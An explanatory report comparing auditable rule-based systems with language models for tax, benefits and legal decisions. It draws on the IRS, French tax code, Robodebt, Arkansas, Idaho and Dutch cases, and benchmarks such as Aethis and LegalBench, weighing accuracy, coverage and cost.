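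Direct File opened in 2024, and the Trump administration cancelled it after the 2025 filing season (Smith and Zucker, *Reviving Direct File*, 2026). According to a Johnson & Wales University summary of the official report, taxpayers used it to file over 140,000 returns in the first season and over 296,000 in the second. 404 Media reported that the IRS released most of the code in 2025, and the *Direct File* repository was still online in November 2026. The former technical lead who blogs as alexthemark sees the release as an answer to people who suspected that the IRS would cheat taxpayers, since they can now inspect the code themselves.

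The IRS still uses the Fact Graph to run its Tax Withholding Estimator, which helps workers and retirees estimate how much tax to have withheld from their pay. In March 2026, the agency announced a new version that covers the tax breaks for tips and overtime in the One, Big, Beautiful Bill, a tax law signed in July 2025 (*Updated Tax Withholding Estimator*, 2026). An engineer who worked on it writes on the blog Unplanned Obsolescence that the code is open source and, for the first time at the IRS, open to public contributions. The stakes are lower than for a tax return, though, because nobody files the estimate.

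### France's income tax program

The French tax authority, DGFiP, has calculated income tax since 1990 with an explicit program written in its own language, M. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, found 92,000 lines of M in the version for 2018. Each line is fairly readable. For example, to give a larger tax break to households with more than two children, a programmer would write the condition as "CHILDRENCOUNT + 0 > 2".

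Programmers write "+ 0" in M to turn a blank into a number. An empty box on the tax form has the value "undefined", which M treats as zero when adding a number to it but leaves undefined when multiplying. M also rounds by adding 0.50005 before cutting off the decimals, where ordinary rounding adds 0.5, so 100.49996 euros becomes 101 instead of 100. Anyone who recalculates the tax with ordinary arithmetic may be a euro out and not know why.

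The team took over a year to work out how M behaves. They entered invented cases into DGFiP's online simulator and compared the results, until the agency let them read the source code of its own tools in its offices, on condition that they took no information away.

A larger obstacle was code that DGFiP has not published. M could not express some calculations involving returns from several years, and by 1995 the agency no longer had the expertise to extend the language, so its programmers wrote the missing logic in C, a general-purpose language. This layer grew to 35,000 lines. Without it, outsiders could not reproduce a tax bill, even though they had most of the rules.

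The replacement, Mlang, is a compiler that translates M into code a computer can run. It comes with an extension of M for the logic that used to be in C. It passes all of DGFiP's private, lawyer-written tests, of which Bae counts 476 usable ones for 2018. The software company OCamlPro began adapting it for the agency in July 2021, and DGFiP first used it in production in 2024. According to OCamlPro's review of that year, Mlang computed the same results as the old compiler, without the overflow errors that staff had had to inspect by hand. The company was then still moving the multi-year calculations out of C.

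The original GitHub page for *Mlang* has been read-only since 30 January 2026. The project has probably moved, since an index of French public code now lists it under the account of the tax authority, DGFiP.

*The Mlang compiler*, MLanguage's old page, warns that passing DGFiP's tests means only that Mlang reproduces DGFiP's calculation, which may itself depart from the tax code. This warning applies to most audits of this kind. Catala places each piece of code under its paragraph of law, but M does not, so checking the calculation against the statute remains a separate and much longer job.

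### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must contain the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. So a benefits system could apparently comply with a log that has no paragraph links and no trace.

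Providers and users of a high-risk system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. That is short for a benefit dispute. If the agency deleted its log of Ana's March refusal in September, her tribunal would have no log to examine in November. Keeping everything for ten years also causes a problem, because the record contains her payslips and the condition of her home, and data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary. An agency could set the deletion date after the deadline for the last possible appeal.

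These duties apply only from December 2027. Software that only executes rules written by people may fall outside the Act, which could exclude programs as simple and damaging as the one behind Australia's Robodebt scandal.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment benefit fortnightly, and by law each payment depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015, the government compared past payments with annual earnings from the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person did not produce payslips, often from years earlier, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights, and the government demanded repayment on that basis.

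A simplified benefit shows the error. Suppose it pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. Mia received the full payment for the last 13 fortnights of the year, $6,500 in all, and the tax office reports that she earned $26,000 that year.

```
Average earnings      26,000 / 26                =  1,000 per fortnight
"Correct" benefit     500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100)  =     50 per fortnight
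For 13 fortnights     13 × 50                    =    650
Alleged debt          6,500 − 650                =  5,850
```

Whether she owes anything depends on when she earned the money.

| Mia's earnings | What she really owes | What averaging says |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights, then nothing | $0 | $5,850 |
| $1,000 in every fortnight | $5,850 | $5,850 |
| Nothing at first, then $2,000 in each of the last 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $5,850 |

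In the first row, Mia worked for half the year, lost her job and claimed honestly. The annual figure is the same in all three rows, so nobody can tell the rows apart from that figure alone. A proper audit record would have exposed the problem immediately, because it would have required a source for the entry "earnings in fortnight 14: $1,000", and there was none.

Dividing by 26 is an easy rule to read, and the fortnightly test was in a public statute. Lawyers in the social services department read both in 2014, before the scheme began, and advised that averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, tribunal members cancelled individual debts for the same reason. Those rulings stayed unpublished, and the government did not appeal against them but kept averaging other people's incomes. Only in November 2019 did it concede, in a Federal Court test case, that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.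 In May 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts worth 721 million Australian dollars. A royal commission set out the history in 2023.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

In January 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm for setting the hours of home care that disabled and elderly people received. Nurses filled in a long questionnaire, and the software sorted each person into one of a fixed number of groups, each with set weekly hours. One woman with cerebral palsy had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse could tell her only that the computer had decided.

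The sorting rules were explicit enough for a specialist to follow, but the people they affected did not have them. Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas gained access by suing the state. Their cases showed that the software did not account properly for diabetes, and that a coding error concerning cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The program that ran therefore differed from the written method, which is why a record needs the software version as well as the rules. A state judge struck down the system in May 2018 because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The coding errors alone might have led only to a corrected version of the same algorithm.

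Idaho used a formula to set the yearly budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell sharply in 2011, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued, and a federal court ordered the state to disclose it. The formula was in a spreadsheet, and anyone could follow the arithmetic, but the weights came from unreliable data. The state had discarded most of its past records because they were incomplete or plainly wrong.

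The Idaho court restored some budgets early in the case, and in March 2016 it held that the tool violated due process. The state agreed to develop a new one in a settlement the following year. Nobody could have found this fault by tracing one person's budget, so the audit record for a weighted formula also has to cover the data used to set the weights.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, an explicit rule and an opaque model together harmed parents who received a childcare allowance. The allowance covered most of their childcare costs, and they paid the rest themselves. If they had not paid their full share, the tax authority demanded the entire allowance back.

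Suppose childcare cost 12,000 euros, the allowance was 10,000 and the parents owed 2,000 but paid only 1,500. With the allowance, they had covered 11,500 of the 12,000 euros. A proportionate reading of the law would leave them 10,000 × 11,500 / 12,000 = 9,583 euros, so they would repay 417. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they had to repay all 10,000.

From 2013, the tax authority also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but did not learn why the model had selected them. The model could thus make the authority more likely to examine a family's file, and the rule then turned a small shortfall into a ruinous debt. Families could also come under scrutiny without the model, because investigators targeted all the customers of certain childminding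 agencies.

Parents could not read the model, and the Dutch data protection authority found only in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. By contrast, the country's highest administrative court had read the repayment rule in case after case and upheld the harsh interpretation. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of a group of parents, and one of the tax authority's own lawyers advised compensating them. The court changed its reading in October 2019, although parliament had not changed the relevant text. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

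### Auditable and audited

| System | In use from | Early warning | Stopped or struck down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | 2014, department lawyers | November 2019 |
| Arkansas home care | January 2016 | 2016, first lawsuit | May 2018 |
| Idaho budgets | 2011 | January 2012, lawsuit | March 2016 |
| Dutch full repayment | Early 2010s or before | 2017, ombudsman and in-house lawyer | October 2019 |

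In each case at least two years passed between the warning and the correction. These cases are weak evidence of how quickly agencies usually repair explicit systems, because they are scandals, and an error fixed within days does not lead to a royal commission. But they do show that a readable rule can do harm for years even while people are reading it.

An auditable record helps only when someone with access looks at it, recognises the error and has the power to stop the system. In Australia, the department's lawyers had access and saw the problem, but other officials could overrule them. The tribunal members could act on only one debt at a time. The lawyers in Arkansas and Idaho had clients and a reason to look, but spent much of their effort getting access. In the Netherlands, the judges had both access and power, but for years they thought the rule was right.

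An agency can catch some faults before anyone complains by having an outside auditor rerun a random sample of decisions every month. If a fault affects 2 percent of decisions, the chance that a sample of 150 includes at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 percent. If it affects one decision in a thousand, the chance is only 14 percent, so finding rare faults still depends on people complaining. A useful rule would require the agency, whenever a tribunal overturns a decision, to search its records for every other case that used the same step.

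The auditor also has to compare the decisions with the statute. An auditor who checked Mia's debt only against the government's instructions would have divided 26,000 by 26, got 1,000 and approved the debt.

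## Accuracy, coverage and cost compared with opaque models

A complete audit record is little help to applicants if the system makes more mistakes than an opaque model would, or covers so few cases that most people wait months for an official. The case for opaque models is strong on both points. A language model can answer questions in any area of law once someone supplies the text, while only a few statutes have a tested rule base. It can process letters and inspection reports directly. When parliament amends a statute, an agency can give the model the new version the same day, and the developer's next model may make fewer mistakes without any work by the agency.

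Some judges already use this flexibility. The University of Chicago Law School describes a US appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, a question few people would have written a rule for in advance. The judge found the answer helpful, although the issue did not decide the case. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for private disputes, and such platforms could make decisions much faster and cheaper.

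### One accident, 61 judges and 200 runs

The best-known result in favour of opaque models comes from *Silicon Formalism*, in which Posner and Saran reused an experiment by Klerman and Spamann. The original experiment gave each of 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to an invented lawsuit. In the lawsuit, a woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap.

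The answer depends on where the court sits. Wyoming uses a rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived. They created eight versions by varying the court, the place of the accident and which friend was more sympathetic. In every version, the friends lived in one state and the accident happened in the other, so the two courts should always reach opposite results.

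The judges followed the law 52 percent of the time. GPT-5 gave the intended answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each version, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. Only older models without special training in reasoning did slightly worse than the judges.

| Court and accident | Correct law | Judges right if the plaintiff is sympathetic | Judges right if the defendant is sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
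| Wyoming, accident in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming, accident in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 100% | 75% |
| South Dakota, accident in Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota, accident in Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 18% | 33% |

Only about eight judges saw each version, so one judge can shift the score for that version by about 12 percentage points. If all eight versions count equally, the judges' overall score rises from 52 to 61 percent, because more judges happened to get the versions that judges found hard.

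Sympathy for one of the friends made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy, but the cap on damages apparently did. Averaged over the versions, judges were right 76 percent of the time when the law left Parker's damages uncapped and 46 percent when it capped them. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to give a badly injured woman a third of her loss. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps. Some of the judges' errors may therefore reflect disagreement with the law. In South Dakota, some judges who chose the other state may have acted lawfully, because Posner and Saran are not certain that the standard always points to the friends' home state.

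GPT-5 made no errors in 200 runs on this lawsuit. For n independent runs without an error, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, which is 1.5 percent here. All 200 runs concern the same accident, so they set no limit on errors in other lawsuits. The court had already found the facts, and GPT-5 received both sides' arguments and the legal sources and had only two answers to choose from.

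A program with two rules, one for each court, would also have scored 100 percent. The experiment compared GPT-5 with judges, so it cannot show that a model applies the law better than explicit rules do. However, GPT-5 found and applied the right rule in a stack of legal documents without anyone writing a program first. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, but this test cannot measure how much the newer model has improved because GPT-5 made no mistakes on it.

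An earlier experiment used a harder case and an older model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal from Posner's lecture. Sympathy for the defendant had influenced 31 federal judges in that appeal, but GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had done. Prompting it to act more like a judge made no difference.

The later published version, *Judge AI* (2026), stresses that GPT-4o and the judges agreed most of the time. In three of the four versions of the appeal, their rates of upholding the conviction differed by 3, 4 and 16 percentage points. The main gap was in the remaining version, where precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant and GPT-4o always upheld the conviction. An office that applies an income limit has good reason to prefer this behaviour, though some people would want a judge to depart from precedent for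 a sympathetic defendant.

### Other tests of legal work

Language models also do well on tasks with no single right answer. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which 16 US law professors wrote 40 typical questions for contract-law courses. They then rated short answers without knowing whether a model or another professor had written them, and rated the models' answers higher. They flagged 3.5 percent of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.1 percent of the professors'. However, they were judging explanations for students, and a clear explanation is easier to produce than a correct decision in a disputed case.

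Models can also help with professional tasks. Posner and Saran summarise a 2025 experiment by Schwarcz and co-authors in which advanced law students used reasoning models or tools that retrieve legal sources. Their productivity rose by about 30 percent on some tasks and more than 100 percent on others, such as drafting and analysing letters and complaints. Because the students remained responsible for the work, the experiment is evidence that models are useful as assistants, but it provides little evidence of how well they would work alone.

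Most of these results come from American law. Newer benchmarks are broader: *GPBam* (2026) uses German public law exams, *CrossLex* (2026) covers several jurisdictions, and *RuleTrek* (2026) has AI agents apply rules in complex scenarios. But none of them measures how often a particular product would be wrong about an agency's own claims. Neel Guha and colleagues propose that a public body run such tests, according to Stanford HAI. One candidate is the US standards agency NIST, which already tests face recognition. If money is short, they would start with areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask a chatbot instead of a lawyer.

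### Nested exceptions and silent changes

The Aethis benchmark tests rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions, a kind of question that should suit a solver well. It has 225 invented cases in four sets. Two sets cover requirements for British citizenship, one covers an invented law on spacecraft crews, and one covers an invented insurance policy for construction projects. *Confidently Wrong*, the paper that presents the benchmark, comes from three people affiliated with Aethis. The company has a commercial interest in the result because it makes the competing solver and is trying it out with immigration solicitors.

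The spacecraft law requires 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt in every case. As a rule, this becomes:

```
The flight requirement is met if
      (500 hours and a licence)
   or (aged 60 or over and the mission is not orbital)
   or (1,000 hours)
```

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails the first two lines and meets the third. Claude Opus 4.6 still rejected this applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 accepted them each time.

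In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. Its seven errors were all wrongful refusals, and it got none of those cases right in ten further runs of each. A majority vote over several runs would therefore not have corrected the errors, and a consistency check would not have detected them. Aethis then wrote a prompt that warned the model to consider each exemption separately. Wrongful refusals fell to four, but the model now wrongly approved 20 applicants, and its accuracy dropped to 65 percent.

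A month later, Aethis ran the tests again using the same model names.

| Model and set | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 (16 cases added) |

Aethis concludes that the developers changed the models without announcing a new version. Chance could easily explain Sonnet's two extra errors, but it is unlikely to explain Opus's improvement, because Opus's seven failures had been so stable. Faults in the testing could also explain the changes. Aethis had already corrected one result because its software cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers and counted them as wrong, and it withdrew a GPT-5.4 result that it could not reproduce.

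Even an improvement to a model causes problems for an appeal. If the agency refused Ana in March and a tribunal reruns her file in November, an updated model under the same name may give a different answer, and nobody can tell whether the March answer was a mistake or an accident of that version. The tribunal may be unable to rerun the file at all if the model has been withdrawn, as GPT-5.3 was when OpenAI removed it between Aethis's two tests. An agency can avoid this without a solver by running a model with published weights on its own computers and keeping a copy. It then has to do without improvements until it installs and tests a new version.

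The Aethis solver got all 225 cases right, but this score means little because Aethis defines accuracy as agreement with the same formal rules that the solver runs. For one set of cases, a program calculated the expected answers from the rule. Like the solver in the altered SARA test, the Aethis solver was bound to agree with answers derived from its own rules. Aethis also prepared these rules without a language model, while its product uses one to draft rules, so the score doesn't measure how well the product writes them.

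When the strongest models began to get everything right, Aethis added 20 harder insurance cases and recorded reasons for each expected answer before running the solver. The solver got all 20 right, GPT-5.4 got 19 or 20 depending on how long Aethis let it reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. No insurance professional has checked the answers, and differences of one or two cases are too small to rank the systems.

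### The LegalBench comparison

Aethis's test on LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, is more informative because people outside Aethis wrote the questions and answers. It covers 949 cases from nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads each case and extracts the facts, and the solver applies rules that a language model drafted from the task description. The other models answer directly.

| Tasks | With the solver | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Opus 4.7 alone | GPT-5.4 alone |
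|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that Aethis chose (99 cases) | 97.0% | 75.8% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| Six drawn at random (850 cases) | 94.6% | 93.6% | 93.1% | 59.5% |
| All nine | 94.8% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 62.7% |

Aethis chose the three tasks because they require checking that several conditions are all met, as in deciding whether a court has power over a defendant from another state. The solver has a large lead on these tasks. On the randomly chosen tasks, most of which involve checking whether a single passage has some feature, its lead over the two Claude models is small enough to be due to chance.

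GPT-5.4's low score on the random tasks comes mostly from the prompt. On one task about contract clauses, it answered "yes" almost every time and scored 53.9 percent when the prompt included worked examples. Without the examples, it scored 92.9 percent.

The comparison also gave Aethis's system some advantages. Its developers could see the test cases while they tuned the rules for the three chosen tasks, and they could add guidance from legal practice that the models on their own did not receive. Part of the system's lead may therefore come from better instructions. In a further test on whether statements count as hearsay, the solver raised Sonnet's accuracy from 76.6 to 90.4 percent, but it raised the accuracy of the stronger model, Opus 4.7, only from 83.0 to 86.2 percent.

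All these models date from April 2026 or earlier. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* gives release dates of 5 March for GPT-5.4 and 16 April for Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later. By December, the leading public models were GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The scores show which kinds of question were hard in spring 2026, but an agency choosing a system now would need to rerun the public test cases.

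### What the two designs cost

Aethis puts the cost of a GPT-5.4 answer at about 2 cents and the cost of running its own solver at almost nothing. That saving is small compared with the cost of encoding the law. At the pace of Catala's developers, a lawyer and a programmer working together would need about 53 hours to encode all of section 121 of the US tax code, or about 107 person-hours. At $100 an hour, that is $10,700, so an agency would have to process 535,000 cases to recover the money from model fees alone. If a language model also has to read each file for the solver, the agency may save no fees at all.

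Fewer errors can save much more. Roughly,

number of cases to break even = cost of building ÷ (fees saved per case + fall in error rate × cost of an error)

If the solver lowers the error rate by one percentage point and an average error costs $500, it saves $5.02 per case and pays for itself after about 2,130 cases. If the model is already as accurate as the solver, breaking even takes 535,000 cases. The formula leaves out maintenance costs. If parliament rewrites a section every year, the solver's encoding of that section has to pay for itself within the year.

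Opaque models need preparation too, because someone has to measure how often they are wrong. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model errs in fewer than one case in a thousand, an agency has to see it answer about 3,000 test cases without error. Running them costs $60 at 2 cents each, but a lawyer who spends ten minutes preparing each expected answer needs 500 hours. The agency can reuse the test cases when the developer changes the model, but when the law changes, a lawyer has to check which expected answers are now wrong.

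A rule base also needs test cases, but a reviewer can read its rules as well. After an amendment, a solver can search for applicants whose results would differ under the old and new rules, so the reviewer can concentrate on those differences. With a language model, the agency only has to replace the text it gives the model, but the model may still use last year's amounts from its training data.

### The comparison by task

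How explicit architectures compare with opaque models depends a good deal on the task. The accuracy figures in the table below come from Han and colleagues for tax returns, Singh and Castillo for reoffending, and Sójka and Kowalczyk for contract bills. "Model" means a language model, except in the reoffending column, where it means CatBoost.

| | Tax and benefits | Reoffending risk | Contract terms | Precedent |
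|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rules 100%, model 66% of returns | Point score 70.0%, model 70.7% (balanced accuracy) | Rules 99.5%, model 82.8% of bills | Solver exact once it has the factors; models uneven |
| Cases covered | Rules: what someone has encoded. Model: all | Both: everyone with the necessary records | Rules: translated clauses. Model: whole contract | Rules: listed factors. Model: new features too |
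| Consistency across runs | Rules: same result for the same facts. Model: may vary | Both: same result | Rules: same result for the same facts. Model: may vary | Rules: same result for the same factors. Model: may vary |
| Cost to build | Rules: high. Model: testing | Both: low once the data exist | Rules: engineers review clauses. Model: testing | Rules: people code old cases. Model: testing |
| Cost per case | Rules: almost nothing, plus reading the file. Model: cents | Both: almost nothing | Rules: about a tenth of the model's tokens | Rules: coding the new case. Model: cents |
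| When the law changes | Rules: edit and retest. Model: replace the text and retest | Both: may need new outcome data and training | Rules: translate changed clauses. Model: supply the amendment | Rules: add factors, recheck old cases. Model: supply the ruling |

The tax figures may come from slightly different sets of returns, and the contract test used models that are now old. Still, explicit rules do best where a case has many branches and a right answer, while language models cover more cases in every column where they appear. For predicting reoffending, the two designs are close on accuracy, coverage and cost, so an agency loses very little by choosing the readable one.

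Accuracy and coverage trade off against each other, so it helps to combine them in one calculation. Suppose a rule base decides 8,000 of 10,000 claims and gets 1 percent wrong, while officials decide the other 2,000 and get 5 percent wrong. Together they make 180 errors. A language model that decides all 10,000 claims and gets 4 percent wrong makes 400. Using the rule base and officials therefore avoids 220 errors, but if each referral to an official costs $270, the agency pays $540,000 for referrals, or about $2,450 per error avoided. That price is reasonable if an error means a family loses its home, but not if it means a small payment arrives late.

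### If models keep improving

Good evidence supports the forecast that better models will remove the accuracy argument for using solvers. On the SARA tax amounts, the solver's benefit had almost vanished by GPT-5.1. On the Aethis insurance cases, three models had caught up with the solver by April 2026. Aethis writes that its claim of a structural advantage would be substantially weaker if a model reached 95 percent on its own on the 949 LegalBench cases. Opus 4.7 had already reached 92.6 percent, so a current model may well reach 95 percent.

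Long calculations are the main reason to doubt that the gap will close everywhere. If a tax return needs 200 steps and a model gets each step right 99.8 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get about 67 percent of returns completely right (0.998²⁰⁰). That is close to what GPT-6 achieved with web search. To get 99 percent of returns right, the model would need to be about 99.995 percent accurate per step. Models may become that accurate, but they can also reach the 99 percent target by writing and running a program for the calculation. This makes the arithmetic explicit, and a reviewer can check it if the agency keeps the program. The model would still interpret the statute afresh in each case.

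The other forecast is that the same improvement will make rule bases cheap to build. The tax rules that GPT-6 wrote for Han and colleagues needed almost no repair. If a model can write in an hour what takes a lawyer and a programmer 107 working hours, the main cost of building them largely disappears, and rule bases become affordable for small programmes and laws that change every year.

An example from mathematics suggests that checking could also come to take little work. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. The proof came with a version for the proof assistant Lean. A mathematician who trusts Lean can know that the proof is valid without reading it, and only has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match the conjecture, whose meaning experts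 agree on.

Law has no such agreed statement, so no proof can show that Catala code matches a statute. A person has to read the rules themselves instead, and these can run to hundreds of pages.

Models can reduce how much a lawyer has to read, though. If a statute has 500 rules, about as many as Sergot and colleagues estimated for the British Nationality Act, and a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 125 hours. If several models translate the statute separately and their versions differ on 50 rules, the lawyer can settle those in 12.5 hours. Because the models may share a misreading, the lawyer should still read a random sample of the other 450 rules, and every rule that can take away someone's income or home.
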